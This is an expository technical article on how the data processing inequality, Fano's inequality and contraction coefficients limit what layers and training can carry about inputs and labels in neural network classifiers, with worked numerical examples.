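# How the data processing inequality, noisy layers and limited labelled data restrict what a trained classifier can learn about its inputs

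## Background: information in bits and the two chains in a trained classifier

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures information in bits. One of its theorems, the data processing inequality, is that nothing done to a signal after it leaves its source can add information about the source. This holds for copying, filtering, compression, added noise and computer programs. The theorem applies in two ways to a trained classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs such as photographs into classes. It applies when a photograph passes through the program's successive layers, and when training turns a finite set of labelled photographs into a set of numerical weights. Working out how much the theorem restricts the classifier in each case requires a measure of information and a precise description of which quantities depend on which.

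### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity A takes the value a with probability p(a), its entropy is

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ (1/p(a)),

where the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A label with ten equally likely classes, such as the digit in a picture of a handwritten numeral, has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Entropy falls when some values are likelier than others: if one class accounts for 91% of the pictures and the other nine for 1% each, the label has only 0.72 bits. These figures also have a reading in yes-or-no questions. The best questioning strategy needs at least H(A) questions on average, and never more than one above that. For ten equal classes the best average is 3.4.

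Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the uncertainty about A that remains on average for someone who knows B. One computes the entropy of A separately for each value b, then averages:

H(A|B) = Σ p(b) H(A|B=b).

A single observation can increase uncertainty, but the average entropy after an observation never exceeds the original entropy. Suppose a bell rings if at least one of two fair coins lands heads. The entropy of whether it rings is 0.81 bits. If someone learns that the first coin landed tails, ringing and silence become equally likely, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. If they learn that it landed heads, the bell is certain to ring, and the entropy falls to 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the average entropy is 0.5 bits.

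Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

The mutual information between A and B is the average number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero when A and B are independent, and it is symmetric, so knowing A reduces uncertainty about B by the same amount. If a blurred picture of a digit always leaves two equally likely candidates, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the picture carries 2.32 of the label's 3.32 bits.

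The last of the basic quantities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same values:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(a) log₂ (p(a)/q(a)).

D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q coincide and positive otherwise. It is not a distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value. For example, if P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that always lands heads, then D(Q‖P) is 1 bit, while D(P‖Q) is infinite. A long run of heads makes Q very probable but never certain, whereas a single tail rules Q out.

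Mutual information is itself a divergence. It compares the actual joint distribution of A and B with the one they would have if they were independent, I(A;B) = D(P_AB‖P_A P_B). According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined the quantity in a different form, and Robert Fano gave it this one. Divergence also turns up in the way engineers train classifiers. Most classifiers output a probability for every class, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, equals log₂(1/q) when the correct class received probability q. The expected loss is then H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label Y that the input X leaves open, plus the average divergence between the true class probabilities and the classifier's. Spreading the probability evenly over ten classes costs 3.32 bits per picture. (Many papers use natural logarithms instead. Their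 unit, the nat, is 1.44 bits.)

Renaming the values of A or B one-to-one does not change their mutual information. For example, shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way leaves I(X;Y) unchanged, although it makes the digits far harder for a person to read. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, describe this as a major drawback of the measure because, when a deterministic rule links inputs to labels, mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one.

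### Channels and Markov chains

A channel, a term from telecommunications, is any step, random or deterministic, that turns an input a into an output b with fixed probabilities p(b|a). An ordinary function is a channel without randomness. The opposite extreme is a channel whose output is independent of its input. Noisy channels fall between the two. The simplest is the binary symmetric channel, which flips a bit with probability δ and otherwise passes it on unchanged. If it carries the result of a fair coin toss, which is 1 bit of information, and δ is 0.1, the receiver still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result. The channel therefore conveys only 0.53 bits, even though the received result is correct 90% of the time.

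Channels placed one after another form a Markov chain. The notation A → B → C means that C depends on A only through B, or in symbols

p(a, b, c) = p(a) p(b|a) p(c|b).

In a chain A → B → C, someone who already knows B learns nothing more about C from A. The reverse, C → B → A, is then also a chain, so the arrows need not follow cause and effect. In any such chain, I(A;C) is at most I(A;B), which is the data processing inequality.

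### Classifiers, training and the generalization gap

A neural network computes its prediction in layers. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, write a typical layer as

h_k = σ(W_k h_(k−1) + b_k).

Layer k multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix W_k, adds a vector b_k, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each resulting number. The entries of all these matrices and vectors are the network's weights, together written W. Layers between the input and the prediction are hidden layers. A hidden layer's output for a given input is a representation, T, and the part of the network that computes T from the input is the encoder.

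The weights usually start as random numbers. Training then adjusts them to lower the loss on a labelled sample S, a list of n inputs with their correct labels. Theorists usually treat these labelled examples as independent draws from one unknown distribution. The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a small random batch of examples, computes the direction of weight change that would reduce the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights slightly that way.

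Low loss on S is a means to an end, since the classifier's users want it to work on inputs it has never processed. The generalization gap is the difference between the two:

gap = (expected loss on new data) − (average loss on the training sample).

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, call the same difference the generalization error, and both names appear in *Free Energy Minimization* (2020). (Tishby and Zaslavsky instead use "generalization gap" to mean a shortfall in bits about the label.) The gap can be wide for a lookup table, a program that stores every training picture with its label and guesses at random on anything else. With ten equally common classes, it makes no errors on the training pictures and is wrong on 90% of new ones. A program that always answers "3" is wrong about 90% of the time on both, so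 its gap is close to zero even though it is useless. A small gap is therefore useful only if the training loss is also low.

### The forward chain and the training chain

Once training has finished and the weights stay fixed, a new example passes through the network along the forward chain:

Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → T_L → prediction.

The first arrow runs from label to picture, the reverse of what a classifier does, because it describes how the data arise. We can imagine drawing a class first and then a picture from that class. The network receives only the picture, so any information its layers contain about that picture's true label must have come through X. The remaining arrows hold because, as Tishby and Zaslavsky point out, each layer works only on the output of the layer before it. If some connections skip layers, we have to count the whole skipped block as a single layer. Each arrow after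 X is a channel that includes the weights, and the uncertainty is about which example comes next.

In the training chain the weights are the output:

θ → S → W.

Here θ is the unknown rule that links inputs to labels. Measuring information about θ in bits requires treating it as a random draw from a set of candidate rules. If there are 1,024 equally likely candidates, identifying the right one takes 10 bits. The sample S is drawn under the rule, and training turns S into the weights W. Xu and Raginsky describe a learning algorithm as a channel from the dataset to the output. This channel is generally noisy because the starting weights and the choice of batches are random. For the chain to hold, S must contain everything that depends on θ and influences the weights. If a developer starts from a network that someone else trained on related pictures, those pictures belong in S too.

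In the training chain, I(θ;W) measures how much information the weights contain about the rule, which is what learning aims to acquire. I(S;W) measures how much they contain about the particular sample, including its accidental features, and it can be large even when the rule is simple. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017), Achille and Soatto describe weights at the two extremes of I(S;W), those that memorise the dataset and those that are constant or pure noise and so contain no information about it.

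The phrase "the information a network has about its inputs" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean I(X;T), the information a layer keeps about a new input, or I(S;W), the information the weights keep about the training inputs. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) distinguishes the weights, which represent past data, from the layer outputs, which represent data the network has yet to receive.

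Either quantity can be large while the other is small. If a network's last hidden layer outputs a single 0 or 1, that layer holds at most 1 bit about a new picture. The network's weights may still contain copies of thousands of training pictures, in which case I(S;W) is millions of bits. In an untrained network, the weights hold no information about any sample, but if the random first layer is invertible, T₁ preserves every detail of the input picture.

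Mixing the two chains can make the data processing inequality appear to fail. Suppose the training pictures are labelled by rolling a ten-sided die, so they carry zero bits about their labels, and a large network is then trained until it reproduces every label. On those pictures, the prediction carries all 3.32 bits of the label. This does not violate the inequality, because the labels reached the predictions through the weights, bypassing X. The inequality applies when Y → X → T is a Markov chain, which is true for fresh examples drawn independently of the training sample but not for examples that shaped the weights.

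### The information bottleneck

Most of the detail in an input has no bearing on its label, which raises the question of what a good representation should keep. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, gave an answer that much later work on neural networks took up. Their example is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound recording, by orders of magnitude, and still preserves the words. If the task is to identify the speaker, though, the transcript discards the wrong things. So they let a second variable, Y, decide what is relevant, and looked for the encoder that minimises

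I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where T depends on Y only through X. The first term asks for a representation that retains little about the input, and the second for one that carries much about the label. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) has the names complexity and relevance for them. The positive number β sets the exchange rate between the two.

As an example of this trade-off, let X be one of 1,000 equally likely pictures, 100 for each digit, and let Y be the digit. The last two columns give the value of the formula, where lower is better.

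| What the encoder outputs | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture itself | 9.97 | 3.32 | 8.30 | 3.32 |
| The digit | 3.32 | 3.32 | 1.66 | −3.32 |
| Odd or even | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Always the same symbol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, a bit about the label counts for less than the bit about the picture needed to carry it, so the best encoder discards everything. At β = 2, the best encoder keeps only the digit. Copying the whole picture scores worse than keeping only the digit in both columns, since the extra 6.64 bits carry no information about Y. The best encoder switches abruptly as β rises because each picture determines its digit. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby explain that when labels are partly random in a smooth way, each β has its own best compromise between compressing the input and keeping information about the label.

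Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed judging every layer of a network by this standard. Researchers now use the bottleneck to analyse networks and as a training objective, according to the introduction to *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck* (2026). The same paper gives a reason to be careful with the relevance term. When a yes-or-no decision rests on many samples of T, an encoder chosen by another measure, Chernoff information, needed 18 to 25% fewer samples once the error was below about 0.2.

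The formula belongs to the forward chain. It contains no sample and no weights, and Tishby and colleagues assumed that the joint distribution of X and Y was available, leaving aside the problem of estimating it from data. In practice the encoder is a product of training, often on the very inputs whose representations one then measures. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, work out what this adds. Write X* for the training inputs, T* for their representations and φ for the trained encoder. Then

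I(X*;T*) ≤ I(X*;T*|φ) + I(X*;φ).

The first term on the right is the bottleneck term, with the encoder held fixed. The second measures how much the encoder itself varies with the training inputs, and it belongs to the training chain. Leaving out the second term can be misleading. Yang and colleagues cite a construction by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues in which an encoder memorises how the training inputs map to their labels but still appears compressed by the original criterion.

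## The data processing inequality and the error floor it sets

For a Markov chain A → B → C, the data processing inequality is

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B).

Xie's *Lecture 4*, slides for an information theory course, sums up the data processing inequality as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The proof takes only a few lines and also gives the exact number of bits that a processing step loses.

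### Proof, equality and sufficient statistics

The proof uses conditional mutual information, the average number of bits by which B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C:

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C).

Like ordinary mutual information, it is never negative. The chain rule splits the information that B and C together carry about A into the part that one of them carries alone and the part that the other adds. Either can go first, so there are two ways to write the same total:

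I(A;B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B)

I(A;B,C) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C).

Because A → B → C is a Markov chain, I(A;C|B) is zero. Setting the two expressions equal then gives

I(A;B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C).

Since I(A;B|C) cannot be negative, I(A;C) is at most I(A;B). I(A;B|C) is exactly the number of bits about A that are lost between B and C. A binary symmetric channel that flips 10% of bits conveys 0.53 bits about a coin toss. If its output passes through a second such channel, a bit flipped twice returns to its original value, so the final result is wrong 18% of the time and carries 0.32 bits, 0.21 fewer than the output of the first channel.

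The proof holds whether the step from B to C is random or deterministic. A reversed Markov chain is still a Markov chain, so I(A;C) is also at most I(B;C). The mutual information between the two ends of a chain therefore cannot exceed the mutual information between any two adjacent variables in it.

The two sides are equal exactly when I(A;B|C) is zero, meaning that B provides no further information about A once C is known. Invertible steps meet this condition because B can be reconstructed from C. Many steps that discard most of B also meet it. Statisticians call a function g(B) a sufficient statistic for A if I(A;g(B)) = I(A;B). Xie and Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, both use the standard example of a bent coin. Suppose someone picks one of two differently bent coins and tosses it 100 times. For either coin, all sequences with 40 heads are equally likely, and the same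 holds for any other number of heads. The order therefore doesn't help identify the coin, and the number of heads is a sufficient statistic. The count takes 7 bits to store, compared with 100 for the full sequence.

A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. It is therefore the most compressed summary that keeps all the information about the label. For a picture X and its label Y, the minimal sufficient statistic is the list of class probabilities p(y|x), because two pictures with the same list provide the same evidence about the label. If every picture determines its digit, the list is equivalent to the digit itself.

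### Layers, skip connections and fixed weights

Applying the inequality at each arrow of the forward chain gives two descending sequences:

I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;T_L)

I(X;Y) ≥ I(Y;T₁) ≥ I(Y;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Y;T_L).

With depth, a network's representations can lose information about the picture and its true label but never gain it. Information about the network's own prediction, however, can only rise with depth, since later layers are closer to that prediction. Extra layers can still be useful. According to *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025), successive layers ideally make the input increasingly compatible with the target, at the risk of losing some relevant information.

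The same reasoning applies to any property of the scene in the picture. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proves a version for binding information, which concerns how features combine into objects. For example, a red square beside a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as a blue square beside a red circle. If one layer's output depends only on which colours and shapes are present, no later layer can distinguish the two scenes.

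In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers, a layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it without violating the data processing inequality. Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, trained a 23-layer network of this type to outline nuclei in pictures of cells, and estimated the information in every layer. Early in training, both I(X;T) and the information about the output rose at the four layers where a skip connection rejoins the main path. Layer 20, for example, receives the outputs of layers 1 and 19, so X → T₁₉ → T₂₀ is not a Markov chain, but X → (T₁, T₁₉) → T₂₀ is. Layer 20 can therefore contain more information about X than layer 19 does, but not more than layers 1 and 19 contain together.

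Lee and Bajić used their estimates to predict which skip connections the network could do without. After about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), layer 17 already had as much information about the output as any layer reached, so the connection from layer 1 to layer 20 should have added nothing useful. A network trained without it reached its best accuracy about as quickly as the original, after 2,000 to 3,000 epochs. When the next connection was also removed, training took about 8,000 epochs, and with a third removed, the network did not catch up within the 10,000 epochs of the experiment. The estimates are rough. Lee and Bajić sorted the possible outputs into 64 clusters to make the estimates feasible, and they advise reading the figures as relative.

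Residual networks have a skip connection around every block. Each block computes an update and adds it to its own input:

T_k = T_(k−1) + f_k(T_(k−1)).

The sums T_k, unlike the updates f_k, form a Markov chain, because each sum depends only on the one before it. If a block's update is always zero, for example, it contains no information about the picture, but the sum passed to the next block still contains everything it did before. In *Skip-It?*, a study of which layers a model for images and text can omit, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) take each hidden state after the update is added, and note that this is why their Markov assumption holds. Such models usually split a picture into patches and mix information between them at every layer, so the state must also include all the patches for the assumption to hold.

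The forward chain has to be defined for particular weights. Suppose training is equally likely to produce either of two networks, each with two layers and a single bit as input. Both layers pass the bit on unchanged in one network and flip it in the other. For someone who does not know which network training produced, the first layer's output is independent of the input and carries 0 bits about it, while the second layer's output always equals the input and carries 1 bit. The second layer appears to gain information because both layers also depend on the weights, which this calculation treats as unknown. For either network on its own, both layers carry 1 bit. Tulsiani uses the same combination, two independent random bits and a third that records whether they differ, to show that learning one variable can raise the mutual information between two others. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018)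 define the chain for particular weights in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, and they allow T to be any set of neurons that separates the input from the prediction.

### Why processing cannot lower the Bayes error

People who use classifiers mostly care about errors, and bits are only an indirect guide to those. The Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach when the true distribution is known, is

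1 − E[max_y p(y|X)],

where E is the average over inputs. The best classifier always picks the likeliest class, and it is wrong with whatever probability is left over.

Processing the input X into T cannot lower this error. Suppose a classifier that receives only T has an error rate of 5%. A classifier that receives X can compute T and then apply the first classifier, so the Bayes error for X is at most 5%. If the step from X to T is random, the second classifier can generate the randomness itself. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, give a formal proof for two classes.

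Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) had already proved the same result in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, and also worked out when processing leaves the Bayes error unchanged. With two classes, this happens exactly when the processing never gives the same output for inputs that favour different classes. This is a weaker requirement than sufficiency. For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of blurry photograph, one showing a cat 90% of the time and the other 60%, with dogs in the rest. The best guess is "cat" for both kinds, and it is wrong 25% of the time overall. An encoder that makes the two kinds indistinguishable leaves that error rate unchanged but loses 0.09 bits of information about the label, because its output no longer shows which guesses are more reliable.

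A small loss of information can cause only a small loss of accuracy. In *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020) show that if a deterministic step loses Δ bits of information about the label, the Bayes error rises by at most √(Δ ln 2 / 2). A loss of 0.01 bits therefore raises the Bayes error by at most 5.9 percentage points. They also construct two-class problems in which the rise comes very close to this limit.

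One of their examples is the ReLU, a function that many networks apply in every layer. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the inputs of both classes are negative, the ReLU maps them all to zero, which can raise the error rate from 0 to 50%. A function that keeps only the negative part can do the same to positive inputs. A layer that outputs both parts avoids this problem, because together they determine the original number.

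Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so nobody can calculate their Bayes error directly. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) estimates it with an invertible network that transforms simple bell-shaped distributions, one per class, into a model of the real data. Invertible transformations leave the Bayes error unchanged, so the model has exactly the same Bayes error as the simple distributions. If the model fits the photographs well, this value is a good estimate of their Bayes error.

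The argument from imitation also works when some errors are worse than others, such as missing a tumour rather than raising a false alarm, because someone with X can still copy any decision that someone with T could make. Blackwell's theorem, as *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) presents it, adds the converse that if one channel is at least as good as another for every possible decision, then processing its output can reproduce the other's. In many pairs of channels, neither is at least as good as the other for every decision, and the number of bits each carries does not determine which one leads to fewer errors.

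### Fano's inequality

Although bits do not fix the error rate, too few of them make errors unavoidable. Fano's inequality gives the minimum. Let M be the number of classes, Ŷ a prediction computed from T, and P_e the probability that Ŷ is wrong. The derivation, which Tulsiani and Xie both give, introduces a variable E that is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. As in the proof of the data processing inequality, we expand one quantity in two ways. The first is

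H(Y,E|Ŷ) = H(Y|Ŷ) + H(E|Y,Ŷ) = H(Y|Ŷ),

because anyone who has both the label and the prediction can check whether they match. The second is

H(Y,E|Ŷ) = H(E|Ŷ) + H(Y|E,Ŷ) ≤ h(P_e) + P_e log₂(M−1),

where h(P_e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P_e. A correct prediction leaves no uncertainty about the label. An incorrect one leaves M−1 candidates, and so at most log₂(M−1) bits. Finally, the data processing inequality for Y → T → Ŷ means that the prediction leaves at least as much uncertainty about the label as T does. Together these steps give

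H(Y|T) ≤ h(P_e) + P_e log₂(M−1).

With ten equally likely classes, the label has 3.32 bits of entropy, so a representation that carries 2 bits about the label leaves 1.32 bits of uncertainty. The right-hand side of Fano's inequality must be at least this large. It is only 0.79 bits at an error rate of 10% and reaches 1.32 bits at about 19%, so every classifier that uses this representation is wrong at least about 19% of the time, regardless of its depth or training time. The minimum error rate is 3.4% if the representation carries 3 bits about the label and 42% if it carries 1 bit. Many textbooks use the version P_e ≥ (H(Y|T) − 1)/log₂ M, which is easier to solve but gives a weaker bound, only 9.7% in the 2-bit example.

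No bound based on entropy alone can be stronger than Fano's inequality. If T contains no information about the earlier 0.72-bit label, with one class at 91% and nine at 1% each, the inequality gives a minimum error of 9%, and always guessing the common class achieves exactly that. *Relations between entropy and error probability* (Feder and Merhav, 1994) gives a tight upper limit on the error of the best classifier. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) uses a slightly looser upper limit, 1 − 2^(−H(Y|T)) with entropy in bits. In the 2-bit example, this limit is 60%.

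The range from 19% to 60% is wide because a representation can carry 2 bits of information about the digit in very different ways. The table compares four representations of ten equally common digits.

| What T reveals about the digit | I(Y;T), bits | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| One digit has probability 81%, and the other nine share the rest equally | 2 | 19% |
| The exact digit 60% of the time, and otherwise nothing | 2 | 36% |
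| Two equally likely candidates 45% of the time, and three otherwise | 2 | 59% |
| Always two equally likely candidates | 2.32 | 50% |

The representation in the last row carries the most information, but it leads to more errors than two of those with 2 bits.

Fano's inequality can also be used in reverse, to calculate a minimum amount of information from a known error rate. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of new pictures from ten equally common classes, its predictions carry at least 3.21 of the label's 3.32 bits. By the data processing inequality, so does every layer that the information passed through. Kolchinsky and colleagues use this to show that when inputs determine their labels and a network makes few errors, its layers all contain nearly the same amount of information about the label, though they can compress the picture by very different amounts.

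### What the inequality leaves open

The data processing inequality allows a step to lose any amount of information, from none to all of it. For noisy steps, contraction coefficients give the largest fraction of the information that can be preserved.

The inequality also does not distinguish between losing information that matters for the label and losing information that does not. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels can contain up to 784 bits, while a label with ten classes has at most 3.32. For problems where the input determines the label, Kolchinsky and colleagues consider a representation that copies the label, like the digit-only encoder in the bottleneck example. Such an encoder could discard more than 99% of the picture's information, and the best classifier would still make no errors. But if each picture consists of a digit on an unrelated random background, an encoder that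 erases the digit and keeps the background loses only 3.32 bits, yet raises the error rate from 0 to 90%.

A low I(X;T) is therefore not a sign of a problem unless it is below the entropy of the label. Below that, some errors are unavoidable, because I(Y;T) can never exceed I(X;T). The 19% minimum applies to any layer that keeps only 2 bits about the whole picture, whichever 2 bits they are.

Whether losing information is harmless also depends on the task. Rimanic and colleagues give the example of an encoder that outputs only whether a point lies inside or outside a circle. This is all a classifier needs if the circle separates the two classes. On another dataset, where points of both classes lie inside the circle, the same encoder raises the Bayes error. An encoder trained on one collection of pictures can therefore lose information that matters for another. Rimanic and colleagues prove,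 however, that the extra harm is small if the two distributions are close enough.

Finally, the inequality does not measure how hard the remaining information is to use. Rimanic and colleagues separate the "safety" of a transformation, meaning how little it raises the Bayes error, from its "smoothness", meaning how simple it is to recover the class probabilities from its output. The data processing inequality concerns only safety. Like shuffling the pixels, encrypting every picture with the same secret key is perfectly safe, but a classifier trained on a few thousand encrypted pictures would do little better than chance. A step that loses information can also make the rest easier to learn from, which is how denoising can help a real classifier even though it cannot lower the Bayes error.

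## Stochastic layers as lossy channels

A layer that adds noise usually loses information, and a stronger version of the data processing inequality gives a minimum for the loss. For a channel from A to B, the strong data processing inequality is

I(U;B) ≤ η · I(U;A)

for every U such that U → A → B. Here U can be anything earlier in the chain, such as the label, the picture or a single property of the scene. The contraction coefficient η is the smallest number for which the inequality holds for all of them. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the channel, so we can calculate it without knowing anything about the pictures. Coefficients multiply along a chain. If each of ten layers has an η of 0.9, at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the information that enters the first layer leaves the tenth. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*,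 survey what mathematicians have learned about these coefficients since Ahlswede and Gács discovered the main example in 1976.

### Flips, erasures and pairs of inputs

The simplest case is the erasure channel, which passes its input on unchanged with probability 1 − δ and otherwise outputs a blank. A blank carries no information, and the receiver can recognise it. Exactly a fraction 1 − δ of the information about any U therefore gets through, and η = 1 − δ. For the binary symmetric channel with flip rate δ,

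η = (1 − 2δ)².

Flips do more damage than erasures because the receiver cannot tell which bits are wrong. At δ = 0.1, η is 0.9 for erasures but only 0.64 for flips. As Polyanskiy and Wu explain, η is also the largest squared correlation between any function of the channel's input and any function of its output. When a fair bit passes through the flip channel, the correlation between input and output is 1 − 2δ = 0.8, and 0.8² is 0.64. Yes-or-no labels that annotators get wrong at rate δ have also passed through a flip channel.

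This is consistent with the earlier calculation that the same channel conveys only 0.53 bits of a fair coin toss. The coefficient η is a maximum over every possible U, and the channel preserves a larger share of the information in weak signals than in strong ones. Suppose U is a fair bit that agrees with the channel's input only 51% of the time. The input then carries about 0.00029 bits about U, and the output carries almost exactly 64% of that.

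Most channels have no such neat formula, but a bound by the mathematician Roland Dobrushin is often easy to calculate. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q,

½ Σ |p(b) − q(b)|,

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. We take two inputs, calculate the distance between the output distributions they produce, and repeat this for every pair of inputs. The largest distance is Dobrushin's coefficient, and η never exceeds it. For flips at a rate of 0.1 it is 0.8, well above the true value of 0.64.

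Pairs of inputs also determine η itself. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Strong Data Processing Constant is Achieved by Binary Inputs*, proved that however many inputs a channel has, its η is that of the two inputs it preserves best. This gives a second way to estimate η. For two inputs a and a′, let

r = Σ √(p(b|a) p(b|a′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs b. The overlap r is 1 if both inputs produce the same distribution of outputs, and 0 if they never produce the same output. Taking the pair with the smallest overlap,

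1 − r ≤ η ≤ 1 − r².

For the binary symmetric channel, r² is 4δ(1 − δ), and the upper limit is exactly (1 − 2δ)².

η depends on the pair of inputs that the channel preserves best, so it can be high even when the channel destroys nearly all the information. For example, a channel with 1,000 equally likely inputs might pass two of them on unchanged and replace each of the other 998 with a random choice from those 998. The output carries 0.02 of the input's 9.97 bits, but η is 1 because the channel never confuses the two preserved inputs. Vandenbroucque, Esposito and Gastpar (2026) show in *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* that a channel with finitely many inputs and outputs has an η of 1 only if some two of its inputs have no output in common. Jadhav (2026), in *Retention Profiles and KL Contraction Bounds in Finite Markov Chains*, proposes also calculating the retained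 fraction for each input separately, and proves that the average of these fractions, 0.2% in the example, is at most η.

### One bit through five noisy layers

Suppose a fair bit passes through five layers, each of which flips it with probability 0.1. The table compares the information that remains with the bound from the strong inequality, which is 0.64 raised to the power of the number of layers.

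| After layer | Chance that the bit is wrong | Information left, bits | Bound, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.531 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.320 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.198 | 0.262 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.125 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.079 | 0.107 |

The bound allows 0.107 bits after the fifth layer, while the exact figure is 0.079. More than half of this gap comes from the first layer, where the signal is strong and only 53% of the information survives. By the fifth layer the signal is weak, and the layer preserves 63% of the information that reaches it, close to the maximum of 64%. Dobrushin's coefficient gives a much looser limit of 0.8⁵, or 0.33 bits.

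Fano's inequality converts these figures into lower bounds on the error rate. The fifth layer's output carries at most 0.107 bits of information about a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every classifier that uses only this output is wrong at least 31% of the time, and the true minimum is 34%.

A single ratio cannot describe both strong and faint signals, so Polyanskiy and Wu also study a curve that gives the most information a channel can deliver for each amount of input information. The curve has an explicit formula for the binary symmetric channel, and applying it five times to one bit gives exactly 0.079 bits. The curve is also useful for channels whose η is 1, because they can still lose much of a strong signal.

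### Gaussian noise and the size of the signal

Another common kind of noisy layer adds a random number from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution to each neuron's output. Whether this destroys much information depends on how large the outputs are compared with the noise. Consider a single neuron whose output lies between −A and A, and let the noise Z have a standard deviation of 1. The two inputs that are easiest to tell apart are the extremes, −A and A. Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, calculate Dobrushin's coefficient for such a limit, and for one neuron it gives

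η ≤ P(|Z| ≤ A),

the probability that the noise itself stays between −A and A. The overlap r of the two extremes is e^(−A²/2), so the result of Ordentlich and Polyanskiy gives

1 − e^(−A²/2) ≤ η ≤ 1 − e^(−A²).

At A = 1, Dobrushin's coefficient is 0.68, and the other two limits place η between 0.39 and 0.63. At A = 3, Dobrushin's is the better of the two upper limits, and η lies between 0.989 and 0.997. The guaranteed loss is therefore very small when the noise is small compared with the range of the outputs. Tripling a neuron's outputs has the same effect on η as cutting the noise to a third, so a network can offset noise by increasing its weights unless something limits its outputs. The activation function tanh limits them to between −1 and 1, and sigmoid to between 0 and 1, but ReLU has no upper limit.

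Limiting a neuron's average power, the mean of its squared output, does not guarantee that noise removes any fixed fraction of the information in that output. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on 99% of pictures, 10 on half of the remaining 1%, and −10 on the other half. Its average power is 1, the same as that of a neuron that always outputs 1 or −1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 almost never makes a 10 look like a 0, so nearly all of the 0.09 bits in the output survive. Making the large outputs rarer and larger, while keeping the average power at 1, brings the surviving fraction as close to 100% as we like. Polyanskiy and Wu use a similar construction to show that η is 1 under any limit on average power.

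Information still disappears in a long chain of such channels, but it can do so extremely slowly. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that after n noisy steps, with any processing in between, the remaining information is at most a constant times log log n / log n. They show that well-chosen processing can achieve this rate when the original message is a Gaussian random number. The value of log log n / log n falls by only about a third between a thousand steps and a million. If every output must stay between −1 and 1, however, each step passes on at most 63% of the information, and less than a billionth is left after 50 steps.

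### Dropout and the width of a layer

A layer with many neurons can carry the same signal in several of them, which makes the signal harder to destroy. Suppose a layer has d neurons with independent noise, and the channel for each neuron on its own has coefficient η₁. The first neuron's noisy output provides at most a fraction η₁ of the layer's information about U, so at least 1 − η₁ is still missing. The second neuron provides at most a fraction η₁ of what is missing, and so on. After d neurons, at least (1 − η₁)^d is missing, and therefore

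η ≤ 1 − (1 − η₁)^d.

Polyanskiy and Wu prove this bound even for cases where each channel's input can depend on the noisy outputs of the earlier ones.

The best-known source of noise in neural networks is dropout, a training technique that sets each neuron's output to zero with probability δ, independently of the others. Its purpose is to reduce the generalization gap. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), He, Yu and Goldfeld show that the contraction coefficient of a dropout layer is

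η = 1 − δ^d.

This is the limit for parallel channels with η₁ = 1 − δ. A layer can reach it if, for example, two pictures produce different nonzero outputs at every neuron. Any surviving neuron is then enough to tell them apart, so the information is lost only if all d neurons drop out at once.

At δ = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.5 for one neuron, 0.999 for ten, and within 10⁻³⁰ of 1 for a hundred. The guarantee therefore barely limits how much information a layer of ordinary width can preserve. Even a hundred successive layers of ten neurons at this dropout rate could preserve up to 91% of the information about some U.

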